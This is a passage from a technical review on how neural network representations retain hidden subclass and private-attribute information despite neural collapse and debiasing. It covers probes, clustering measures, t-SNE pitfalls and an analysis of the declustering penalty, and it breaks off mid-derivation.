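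### Ten classes under five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, studied the structure that remains within a collapsed class. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the five merged labels. If neural collapse fully described the resulting representations, airplanes and dogs would end up at the same point.

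To follow what happened, they computed the average squared distance between the representations of every two original classes $A$ and $B$:

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A,\; b \in B} \lVert h(a) - h(b) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(a)$ is the last-layer vector of image $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of images in class $A$. The distances within each original class shrank first, so the vectors formed ten clusters even though the network was trained on only five labels. The airplane and dog vectors moved closer together later. By the end, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ had fallen as the theory predicts, but airplane vectors were still closer to each other than to dog vectors.

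Plots of each merged class showed two separate clusters, one for each original class, and these were still there after 1,000 passes over the training data. The plots came from t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. It can exaggerate gaps, so the numerical test that Yang and colleagues ran is stronger evidence:

1. Use t-SNE to reduce the training vectors in each merged class to two dimensions.
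2. Split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, without looking at the original labels.
3. Treat the resulting ten clusters as classes, and train a linear classifier to predict them from the full last-layer vectors.
4. Run this classifier on the test images, try every way of matching clusters to the original classes, and keep the best result.

The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, about as often as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A classifier that predicted the merged label perfectly but had no other information would be right about half the time. Choosing the best match between clusters and labels uses the true labels, but only to name the clusters, so it can't account for the difference.

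This is implicit clustering in the sense used by Coavoux and colleagues, and here the clusters reveal the hidden classes. An attacker would need only a few labelled images to match each cluster to a hidden class.

Yang and colleagues also did the reverse and split each class at random into two, which gave 20 labels. Early in training, the vectors formed 10 clusters instead of 20. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. The vectors still reflected the resemblance between the images, even though the network had learned to give the two halves different labels.

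*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) had already clustered the representations of classifiers trained on broad labels to find hidden subclasses on which the classifiers did badly. According to Yang and colleagues, that paper attributed the separation to differences in accuracy between subclasses, but they found the clusters in their own experiments without any such difference.

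The effect depends on the architecture. Yang and colleagues also found it in DenseNet, but not in VGG, an older design, where the merged classes drew together from the start. They don't explain why. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad labels for larger photographs. The clusters matched the hidden subclasses best in the first of VGG's three final layers, but at the end of the ResNet. Yang and colleagues examined only the last layer before the output, so they may have missed clusters in VGG's earlier layers. However, the two studies used different images and slightly different versions of VGG. Nguyen and Kornblith also found weaker clusters in a Vision Transformer than in the ResNet.

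### A theorem for Gaussian clusters

Yang and colleagues prove that clusters with a shared label can stay apart in a much simpler network. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, and an example $i$ from cluster $p$ is the centre of the cluster plus noise:

$$x_i = \mu^{(p)} + \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \kappa^2 I)$$

There are four clusters with $n/4$ examples each. Their centres have length $\tau$ and lie at right angles to one another. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$. The network has $m$ hidden units and computes

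$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{m} \sigma(w_r^\top x)$$

where $\sigma(z) = z^3/3$ for $|z| \le 1$ and continues as a straight line on either side. The representation $h(x)$ is the list of the $m$ values in the sum. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ trains the weights $w_r$, which start as random numbers with variance $\omega^2$, to reduce the average of $-y f(x)/2$, where $y$ is the label.

The theorem says that after a number of steps on the order of $1/(\eta\omega\tau^3)$, with high probability,

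$$\lVert h(x_{i_1}) - h(x_{i_2}) \rVert \ll \lVert h(x_{i_1}) - h(x_{i_3}) \rVert$$

for any two examples $i_1$ and $i_2$ from cluster 1 and any example $i_3$ from cluster 2. It requires a small enough $\eta$ and three further conditions, in which $c = 8\kappa\sqrt{d}/\tau$ compares the noise with the length of the centres:

- $n^{1/2} d^{-1/4} \ll c \ll n^{1/2} d^{-1/6}$, so the noise lies within a certain range.
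- $n \ll d^{1/3}$, so each input has far more numbers than there are examples.
- $d^{-1/4} n^{1/2} c^{-1} \ll \tau\omega \ll (\log m)^{-1/2}$, so the initial weights are small, but not too small.

The proof follows a single hidden unit with weights $w$ and tracks two quantities. One is $\zeta_s = w^\top \mu^{(s)}$, its response to the centre of cluster $s$, for $s = 1$ or $2$. The other is $\phi_k = w^\top \xi_k$, its response to the noise in one example $k$ from that cluster. All $n/4$ examples in the cluster push the weights towards their common centre, but only example $k$ pushes them noticeably towards its own noise. Each step therefore changes the two quantities by roughly

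$$\Delta\zeta_s \approx \frac{\eta\tau^2}{8}\,\zeta_s^2, \qquad \Delta\phi_k \approx \frac{\eta\kappa^2 d}{2n}\,\zeta_s^2$$

The second change is $4\kappa^2 d/(n\tau^2)$ times the size of the first, and this ratio is very small under the conditions above. The unit ends up responding almost identically to all examples in one cluster.

The network need not respond identically to both clusters. $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ start as independent random numbers, and each changes at a rate set by its square. A positive value grows faster and faster, while a negative one shrinks towards zero. With high probability, at least an eighth of the units start with $\zeta_1$ clearly positive and $\zeta_2$ negative. These units come to respond much more strongly to cluster 1 than to cluster 2, which keeps the clusters apart. The labels don't require this separation. It comes from random differences in the initial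 weights, and nothing in the loss makes gradient descent undo them.

The theorem covers only the early part of training, while every unit's input is still between $-1$ and $1$, so it can't explain why the sub-clusters in CIFAR-10 survived 1,000 passes. Its conditions are also far from practice. CIFAR-10 has more training images (50,000) than input dimensions (3,072). Yang and colleagues' sample parameter values satisfy the exact conditions in their proof only when $d$ is above $10^{40}$.

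Their simulations are closer to ordinary conditions. They trained a small network on 512-dimensional inputs from eight Gaussian clusters of 500 examples each, merged in pairs. The clusters stayed separate if their centres were far enough apart. The separation grew with the number of input dimensions and hidden units, and weight decay made no difference.

### Does longer training remove the subgroups?

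Networks trained with a different loss, supervised contrastive learning, largely lose the distinctions within each label as training continues. This loss trains an encoder to give similar vectors to examples with the same label. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used it to train a ResNet-18 on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. They used a linear classifier to identify the 100 original classes from the network's vectors. Its accuracy rose for the first 200 passes over the data and then fell. They report 26% accuracy for this loss. Each broad label covers five classes, so guessing from the broad label alone would be right at most 20% of the time, which means the vectors still held a little information about the original classes.

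Xue and colleagues also prove, for a linear encoder, that the loss alone doesn't determine whether subclasses remain distinguishable. In their example the labels are "dog" and "cat", and some animals of each kind are fluffy. One encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss lets a linear classifier tell fluffy dogs from smooth ones almost perfectly. Another reaches the same loss with the smallest possible weights and doesn't encode fluffiness at all. They conjecture that gradient descent tends towards the simpler solution. If so, the information is lost because of how training searches for a solution. But this loss pulls same-label examples together directly, which ordinary classification doesn't, so the result may not apply to the classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained.

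More recent theory suggests that ordinary training also keeps shrinking the differences within a class. In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) take the data into account and prove that, in a three-layer network trained with squared error, the vectors in each class must be close to collapse when the loss and its gradient are both small. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that the spread within classes can shrink on a different schedule from the training loss. A developer who stops when the loss levels off may therefore stop well before most of the collapse has happened.

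Neither result shows that the remaining differences are random with respect to subclass or gender, and an attacker can magnify small differences. The usual measure of collapse may also miss some of the variation. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) maps the connections among the units in each layer, separately for each class. Late in training, these patterns became more variable within a class, even as the last-layer vectors moved closer together. That variation need not correlate with any private attribute. Whether collapse happens may also depend on the data. *CÆNL* (2026) cites work by Hong and Ling on shallow networks, in which the conditions for collapse depend on the architecture and the signal-to-noise ratio.

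### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model learns from a large general collection before anyone chooses a task for it, and it groups similar examples together even when this training uses no labels. Nguyen and Kornblith tested BYOL, an encoder that learns by matching altered copies of the same photograph, on four new image collections. The clusters in its vectors matched the classes in these collections well. They also found that pretraining networks on fine labels instead of broad ones made the clusters only slightly better, unless the new images showed the same kinds of thing as the training images.

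Pretraining also favors representations that keep information the current question doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to three models that take images and text, and asked each a yes-or-no question, such as whether the photograph contained a bicycle. They then trained linear classifiers on the internal state that produces the first word of the answer to predict whether there was a person in the photograph, although no question in this test had asked about people. The classifiers were right 93 to 94% of the time in the best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers given only the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did no better than guessing.

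Fedzechkina and colleagues give two reasons why so much information survives. A general-purpose model must be able to answer follow-up questions about anything in the picture, so discarding what the current question doesn't need could make it perform worse. Each layer of a transformer also adds its output to what it received, which makes it harder for later layers to discard anything. The experiment measures how well a classifier can recover the information, but doesn't show whether photographs with people form a cluster.

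### How well do image classes stand in for private attributes?

Airplanes and dogs are easy to separate because they differ in almost every pixel. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official broad labels of CIFAR-100, which group similar things, and the clusters were much less distinct. Buses, pickup trucks and trains separated from bicycles and motorcycles, but bicycles mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. When the researchers put the 100 classes into 20 groups at random, the classes separated much better. In their simulations with Gaussian clusters, clusters under one label also stayed apart only if their centres were different enough.

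Nguyen and Kornblith found the same on photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, using 13 broad labels that each covered four classes. The clusters matched the classes poorly when the labels were natural, but much better when the researchers assigned classes to labels at random. They suggest that when a label covers very different things, learning separate features for each may be the simplest way to predict it. This fits Song and Shmatikov's conjecture that more varied data produce more complex representations.

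If Nguyen and Kornblith are right, the merged classes differ from private attributes in another way. An image's original class determines its merged label, so a network that recognises dogs has already solved part of its task. By contrast, a reviewer's gender doesn't determine whether her review is positive. Song and Shmatikov found that a gender classifier leaked identity and an indoor-outdoor classifier leaked the type of scene. These were two of the larger leaks they found, and in both the leaked attribute determines the label. The merged-label experiment is a good model for those leaks, but a poorer one for gender in reviews. Hermann and Lampinen's coloured shapes are closer to the reviews, because colour can vary freely among images with the same shape. In their experiments, training weakened the irrelevant feature without removing it.

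The larger difference is probably how much the attribute affects the input. Even the full text of a Trustpilot review contains fairly little information about the writer's gender. Men's and women's reviews are probably similar, more like crabs and lobsters than airplanes and dogs, which would help explain why Coavoux and colleagues' attacker did so badly on gender.

The same contrast can occur within one kind of image. Nguyen and Kornblith describe a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who clustered the representations of a network trained on chest X-rays. Among the patients with a collapsed lung, they found a large cluster with chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat it. Glocker and colleagues saw no obvious grouping by race in their plots, perhaps because race, unlike a chest drain, is neither plainly visible on an X-ray nor closely tied to the diagnosis.

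## Can an attribute be read when no clusters are visible?

An attacker can almost always identify a private attribute correctly even when vectors from the same group are barely closer to one another than to other vectors. Coavoux and colleagues suspected that attackers succeed because the encoder puts people with the same attribute close together, but that is only one way for an attribute to leak.

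### Clusters are enough

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, measure grouping by *nearest-neighbour agreement*. For each vector $i$, they find the $k$ closest vectors, $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$, and count how many have the same label $z$:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[z_j = z_i]$$

With $k = 1$, the agreement is exactly the accuracy of an attacker who copies the attribute of the nearest labelled vector, so high agreement guarantees a leak. When the clusters are clear, like those Yang and colleagues found inside collapsed classes, the attacker also needs very few labelled examples.

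The chance level of $\chi$ differs from the majority baseline. If 70% of reviewers are men and the vectors contain no information about gender, two neighbours agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. An agreement of 0.65 would then be evidence of clustering, even though an attacker who copied the nearest neighbour's gender would be right 65% of the time, while one who always guessed "man" would be right 70% of the time.

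### A leak that distances barely register

Suppose an encoder turns each review into 128 numbers, and half of the reviewers are women. The first number averages 0 for women and 1 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The other 127 are independent noise, unrelated to gender, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The best attacker ignores the noise and guesses "man" whenever the first number is above 0.5. That threshold is five standard deviations from either average, so the attacker's accuracy is $\Phi(5)$, or about one mistake in 3.5 million guesses, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

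The distances between vectors give almost no hint of this. The difference between two independent noise values has variance 2, so each noise coordinate adds 2 to the expected squared distance. The first coordinate adds $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, plus 1 if the two reviewers are of different genders:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2 = \begin{cases} 127 \times 2 + 0.02 = 254.02 & \text{same gender} \\ 127 \times 2 + 0.02 + 1 = 255.02 & \text{different gender} \end{cases}$$

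The squared distance between individual pairs varies far more than this. The square of a normal variable with variance 2 has variance 8, so the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{127 \times 8} \approx 32$. A woman's vector is closer to a randomly chosen woman's than to a randomly chosen man's only about 51% of the time.

Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, call this shape "parallel pancakes". The two clouds of points are thin in the direction that separates them and wide in every other direction. The paper points out that methods based on distance need the clouds to be further apart as dimensions are added, even if the extra dimensions are pure noise. Principal component analysis doesn't help either. In the example, the first coordinate has a total variance of 0.26 and every other coordinate has a variance of 1, so the analysis ranks the only informative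 direction last.

An attacker without labels might still find the two groups. Brubaker and Vempala's algorithm rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction, gives more weight to points near the centre, and finds the direction in which this weighting changes the mean or variance most. It then splits the data at the widest gap along that direction. They prove that it works for two normally distributed groups if a plane separates them well enough. A failure to find clusters therefore shows only that the particular method used did not find them.

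An attribute can also be readable when there is no gap between the groups. Suppose instead that men and women differ by 0.16 in each of 128 coordinates, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best attacker adds up the coordinates and is right $\Phi(0.16\sqrt{128}/2) \approx 82\%$ of the time. Along the sum, the two groups are only 1.8 standard deviations apart, so their combined distribution has a single peak. Sourget and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-ray encoders, with small differences between patient groups spread over many dimensions.

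### What each measure detects

The *silhouette score* compares a vector's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, define it as

$$S = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and average it over all vectors. A score near 1 means tight, distant groups, and 0 means almost no separation.

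Another approach is to cluster the vectors without labels and check whether the clusters match the attribute. With two clusters and two groups of equal size, *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measures the share of points whose cluster matches their group, using whichever pairing of clusters with groups fits better. This share ranges from 50% for random clusters to 100% for a perfect match. For more groups, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match.

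A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train on frozen representations, so the attacker in the three-phase test is a probe. A linear probe can learn only a flat boundary between the groups, while a nonlinear probe can also learn curved or broken ones. The table gives approximate values for the 128-coordinate example, and its first row uses 1,000 vectors per group.

| Measure | What raises it | Value in the example |
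|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | The closest vectors share the attribute | 54% (chance: 50%) |
| Silhouette score | Distances within groups are much shorter than distances between them | 0.002 |
| Match with k-means clusters | The groups differ along a direction in which the vectors vary a lot | 50% (chance: 50%) |
| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates the groups | Almost 100% |
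| Nonlinear probe | Any boundary that the probe can learn separates the groups | Almost 100% with enough data |

K-means fails here because it minimises the average squared distance to the cluster centres. Splitting by gender reduces that distance by 0.25, but splitting any noise coordinate down the middle reduces it by $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, so k-means splits along noise instead. A linear probe succeeds because it has labels, and a few hundred are enough to identify which of the 128 coordinates carries gender.

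Linear probes can miss an attribute even when clusters are visible. If women's vectors gather at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and men's at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the four clusters are obvious, but no straight line separates women from men with more than 75% accuracy. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) gives a two-dimensional example with clear clusters in which a linear probe for colour gets 50% accuracy. A nonlinear probe or a nearest-neighbour attack would find such clusters easily.

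Some authors also use "cluster" in a way that has little to do with distance. *DirectProbe* (2021) uses labels to form clusters that each contain a single label and can be separated from the rest. By that definition, the 128-coordinate example has two perfect clusters.

### Reading a label before clusters form

In real networks too, probes can read classes that clustering does not find. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares linear probes with clusters at successive layers of ResNet152, an image classifier, using 90,000 photographs from 300 classes. The clustering method looks for dense regions separated by sparser ones. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily through the network, while the ARI stayed at zero for most of it. By the time the ARI first rose above zero, the probes had reached their highest accuracy, both for the 300 classes and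 for the broader division into animals and objects. The paper's explanation is that labels let a probe divide the vectors "even when the density is uniform".

Doimo and colleagues found that neighbours in the same network also changed late. The neighbours' agreement with the 300 classes was only 0.10 at layer 142, then jumped to 0.72 within the last few layers. But in a Vision Transformer, clusters began to form several blocks before probe accuracy levelled off, so the order of these two changes depends on the architecture.

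The two cluster measures can also give conflicting results. In iGPT, an image model trained without labels, nearest-neighbour agreement reached 0.35 around layer 20, about a hundred times the chance level, but the ARI was close to zero in every layer. Object classes are an imperfect stand-in for private attributes, but these experiments show that the absence of visible clusters, even in a good classifier, is weak evidence that a probe will fail.

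Nearest-neighbour agreement can be unreliable in high dimensions, where a few vectors, called *hubs*, can be close to almost all the others. At layer 34 of ResNet152, Doimo and colleagues found one photograph among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. When hubs fill most neighbourhoods, agreement gives little information about the rest of the data.

### Why a t-SNE plot proves little

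Researchers often look for clusters in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. The method first converts distances into the probability that $j$ is a neighbour of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

It then arranges points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities are similar to the original ones. If every original squared distance grows by the same constant $C$, the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The plot therefore stays the same, even when $C$ is large enough to make all the original distances nearly equal.

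Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that, for any data set and any fraction $\epsilon$ above 0, there is another data set with the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score $\epsilon$ times as large. A perfectly clustered plot can therefore come from vectors with almost no separation. But adding a constant doesn't change which vectors are nearest, so a nearest-neighbour attacker would do equally well on both data sets, and the silhouette score, rather than the plot, would mislead anyone judging the leak.

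Plots can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added a single point at the average of all the points, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the plot. t-SNE can also fail without such an added point. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real data sets with strong clusters that t-SNE leaves hidden even after tuning.

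The 127 noise coordinates in the worked example also add about 254 to every squared distance, but the amount varies by about 32 from pair to pair. That variation is much larger than the difference of 1 between the groups, so t-SNE would probably show a single blob. If the coordinates added exactly 254 to every squared distance, the plot would show two clean clusters.

Glocker and colleagues also drew t-SNE plots of their chest X-ray disease detector, which showed no obvious pattern for sex or race, although both were readable. When they trained the same kind of network to predict disease, race and sex together, patients of the same sex and race formed local groups in the t-SNE plot. Sex differences then appeared mainly along the direction of greatest variation, and race differences mainly along the third and fourth. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares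 a detector trained on the same data with a large pretrained X-ray model, and finds clear shifts between men and women along all four leading directions only in the pretrained model. An attribute that forms a visible pattern in these plots is probably easy to read, but the lack of a pattern is poor evidence that the attribute is private.

### Word vectors after the gender direction is gone

In the worked example, deleting the first number would remove the leak, but deleting one direction from real vectors may leave the groups mostly intact. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this in *Lipstick on a Pig* for word vectors, which represent single words as lists of numbers.

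Earlier researchers measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One method, Hard-Debias, sets this position to zero for every word except explicitly gendered ones such as "mother" and "queen". Another, GN-GloVe, trains word vectors to concentrate most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users can drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the words with the strongest bias in the original vectors, half of them male-biased and half female-biased, and tested whether they could still detect this bias in the vectors each method produced.

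| Test | Hard-Debias: before | Hard-Debias: after | GN-GloVe: before | GN-GloVe: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match of two k-means clusters with gender, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear probe on 4,000 new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its share of male-biased neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

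Deleting the gender direction leaves most pairs of words about as similar as they were, because most of the distance between two words lies outside that direction. "Nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A nonlinear probe trained on 1,000 words could use such similarities to classify the rest.

The result has held up in some other tests. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) reports the k-means match before and after Hard-Debias for three sets of Dutch vectors: it stayed at 100% for one and 99.9% for another, and went from 61.1% to 60.5% for the third, which was trained with FastText. If the Dutch words were also selected by their position along the gender direction, the FastText vectors are a real example of an attribute that is easy to read along one direction but hardly clusters.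 *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the test on stereotyped professions and finds that most debiasing methods do no better than the original vectors.

The choice of words makes the clusters stronger than they would be in an ordinary vocabulary. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) describes a similar test with the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, in which k-means recovered the gender label of every word. It attributes the result to how researchers construct the data set and calls such data "trivial to debias". Reviewers on Trustpilot aren't selected for writing in an extremely male or female way, so their vectors may not cluster like this.

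Hard-Debias may also have removed the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues argue that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" in the training text, the length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Removing a direction related to frequency before applying Hard-Debias made the k-means clusters match gender much less closely. But they chose that direction by running the clustering test on 1,000 biased words and keeping whichever gave the lowest score, so the test isn't independent evidence that the method works.

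*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses an early erasure method that removes the direction between the average female-biased and average male-biased word embeddings. Afterwards, k-means clusters matched gender with a V-measure of 0.53%, where 0% is no match and 100% is a perfect match. The gender clusters had almost disappeared, but some gender information remained that a small neural network could use.

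## What does a penalty on pairs of examples optimise?

When a private attribute splits people evenly, the declustering penalty depends, on average, only on the distance between the two groups' average representations, not on how widely each group spreads or whether it forms several clusters. Taken literally, the formula that Coavoux and colleagues printed would make private attributes easier to read.

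### The loss for one pair

For every training text $x$, Coavoux and colleagues draw another text $x'$ at random from the training set and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \alpha\,\bigl(0.5 - \ell(z, z')\bigr)\,\lVert r(x) - r(x') \rVert^2$$

The logarithmic term is the usual loss for predicting the task label $y$, and the rest is the penalty. $r(x)$ is the representation of $x$, and $z$ lists the private attributes of $x$, each coded as 0 or 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Coavoux and colleagues set it to 0.1 after preliminary experiments.

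The function $\ell$ is the *normalised Hamming distance*, the share of attributes on which the two texts differ. For $K$ attributes,

$$\ell(z, z') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[z_k \ne z'_k]$$

With gender and age group as the attributes, $\ell$ is 0 for two young women, 0.5 for a young woman and a young man, and 1 for a young woman and an older man. The factor $0.5 - \ell$ is then 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so pairs who share only one attribute contribute nothing to the penalty.

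The gradient of the penalty with respect to $r(x)$ is

$$2\alpha\,(0.5 - \ell)\,\bigl(r(x) - r(x')\bigr)$$

and training moves $r(x)$ in the opposite direction. Suppose two reviews have representations (1, 2) and (5, 5), which are 5 apart, and take one step of size 1 with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the writers have the same attributes, the gradient at (1, 2) is $0.1 \times (-4, -3) = (-0.4, -0.3)$, and the gradient at (5, 5) is the reverse. The step moves the reviews to (1.4, 2.3) and (4.6, 4.7), which are 4 apart. If the writers differ in every attribute, the signs flip, and the reviews move to (0.6, 1.7) and (5.4, 5.3), which are 6 apart.

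### A sign that contradicts the description

The printed formula therefore pulls together the representations of people with the same private attributes and pushes apart those of people with different ones. Coavoux and colleagues describe the reverse, a term that "penalizes pairs of examples" that have similar private attributes and lie in the same region of the representation space. Under the printed formula, two women with identical vectors have a penalty of zero, the lowest possible for a pair with the same attributes.

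The penalty can be corrected either by reversing the sign, so that the factor is $\ell - 0.5$, or by reading $\ell$ as a similarity, the share of attributes on which two texts agree. Both give the same *corrected penalty*, because replacing $\ell$ with $1 - \ell$ turns $0.5 - \ell$ into $\ell - 0.5$.

The sign used in the experiments is unknown. Coavoux and colleagues call $\ell$ a distance. If it is one, the formula is wrong and the description is right, but the code could have followed either. The code in the repository they name, mcoavoux/pnet, would show which sign they used.

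The reported gains in privacy don't settle the question, at least for news articles, where $z$ records which of five people an article names. If each article names exactly one of them, two articles about the same person have a factor of 0.5 in the printed formula. Two articles about different people differ in two of the five entries, so $\ell$ is 0.4 and the factor is 0.1. Both factors are positive, so the printed formula would pull all the articles together, which could hide the names along with some of the topic.

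Even with the sign corrected, the penalty doesn't quite match its description, because its gradient is proportional to the distance between the two vectors. If two women's vectors nearly coincide, the penalty hardly moves them, and it pushes hardest when the vectors are at opposite ends of the space. A penalty on pairs in the same region should push hardest when the vectors are close together and weaken as they move apart.

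### The average over all pairs

Training uses thousands of random pairs, so what the encoder learns depends mainly on the average penalty. Coavoux and colleagues don't compute this average, but for one binary attribute the calculation takes only a few lines.

Let half of the reviewers be women. Write $\mu_1$ for the average of the women's vectors and $\mu_0$ for the average of the men's, and let $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the *group mean difference*. Write $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ for the covariance matrices of the two groups. The trace $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1$, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the average squared distance of the women's vectors from their own average. This is the *spread* of the group. For two independent draws,

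$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r - r' \rVert^2 = \begin{cases} 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 & \text{two women} \\ 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 & \text{two men} \\ \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 & \text{one of each} \end{cases}$$

A quarter of all pairs are two women, a quarter are two men, and half are one of each. The printed factor is $\tfrac12$ for pairs of the same gender and $-\tfrac12$ for mixed pairs. Leaving out $\alpha$, the average of the printed penalty is

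$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0\right) - \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_1 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_0 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2\right) = -\tfrac14 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The spreads cancel, so minimising the printed penalty makes $\Delta$, the difference between the two group averages, as long as possible, which separates women from men. The corrected penalty averages $+\tfrac14 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, so minimising it brings the group averages together.

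The calculation is new only in its application to declustering. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, give the identity behind it. For independent random vectors $X$ and $Y$, with $X'$ and $Y'$ as further independent draws from the same two distributions,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert^2 = 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}X - \mathbb{E}Y \rVert^2$$

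The corrected penalty is one eighth of the left-hand side. Székely and Rizzo point out that the left-hand side is zero whenever the two averages are equal, even if the distributions differ in other ways.

Under the corrected penalty, the average gradient for a woman's review is $\tfrac12 \alpha \Delta$, which doesn't depend on her own vector $r$. Every woman's vector therefore gets the same push towards the men's average, and every man's vector gets the same push towards the women's. This shift leaves all the distances between women unchanged. A real encoder can't move each vector freely, because one set of weights computes them all, but on average the penalty still pushes the vectors only in these directions.

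With several attributes, $0.5 - \ell$ is the average of the factors for the separate attributes. If gender and age group each split the reviewers evenly, the corrected penalty is therefore

$$\tfrac18\left(\lVert \Delta_{\text{gender}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{age}} \rVert^2\right)$$

The penalty does not account for combinations of attributes. Suppose the four combinations of age and gender are equally common, and the encoder gives one vector to young women and older men and another to young men and older women. The difference in group means is then zero for both age and gender, but an attacker who already knows a user's age can determine their gender from the vector.

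A correlation between gender and sentiment also produces a difference between the group means, even in an encoder that represents only sentiment. If 60% of women's reviews and 40% of men's are positive, as in the earlier example, this difference is a fifth of the distance between the average positive and the average negative review. The penalty then pulls positive and negative reviews together, which is why some later penalties also use the task label.

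### Attributes that equal averages don't hide

Despite its name, the "declustering" penalty can leave very obvious clusters in place. In the earlier example, women's vectors are at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and men's are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), in equal numbers. Both groups have the average (0.5, 0.5), so the corrected penalty and its average gradient are zero, and the four clusters stay where they are.

The penalty can also work where there is almost no clustering. In the earlier example with 128 coordinates, only one of which differs between women and men, $\lVert \Delta \rVert = 1$, so the corrected penalty is 0.25 and training would gradually remove the difference. Because the penalty works against differences in group averages whether or not they produce clusters, the intuition that Coavoux and colleagues offer for declustering is a poor guide to when it helps.

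Groups can also differ in spread. For example, vectors might contain 32 normally distributed numbers, each with an average of 0 for both genders but a standard deviation of 1 for men and 0.5 for women. The corrected penalty is zero again, but the squared length of a vector is about 32, give or take 8, for men and about 8, give or take 2, for women. An attacker who guesses "woman" whenever the squared length is below 14.8 is right about 99.7% of the time.

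That boundary is a sphere, so the attacker needs a nonlinear classifier. A logistic regression would learn nothing from these vectors, because the groups have the same average. Even the best flat boundary gives only about 58% accuracy. Coavoux and colleagues' attacker has a hidden layer, so it can learn to measure a vector's length.

### When one group is larger

The spreads cancel only when the groups are equal in size. Let a share $p$ of the reviewers belong to group 1 and the rest to group 0. Two random reviewers both belong to group 1 with probability $p^2$, both to group 0 with probability $(1-p)^2$, and to different groups with probability $2p(1-p)$. Putting these probabilities into the same calculation gives the average of the printed penalty:

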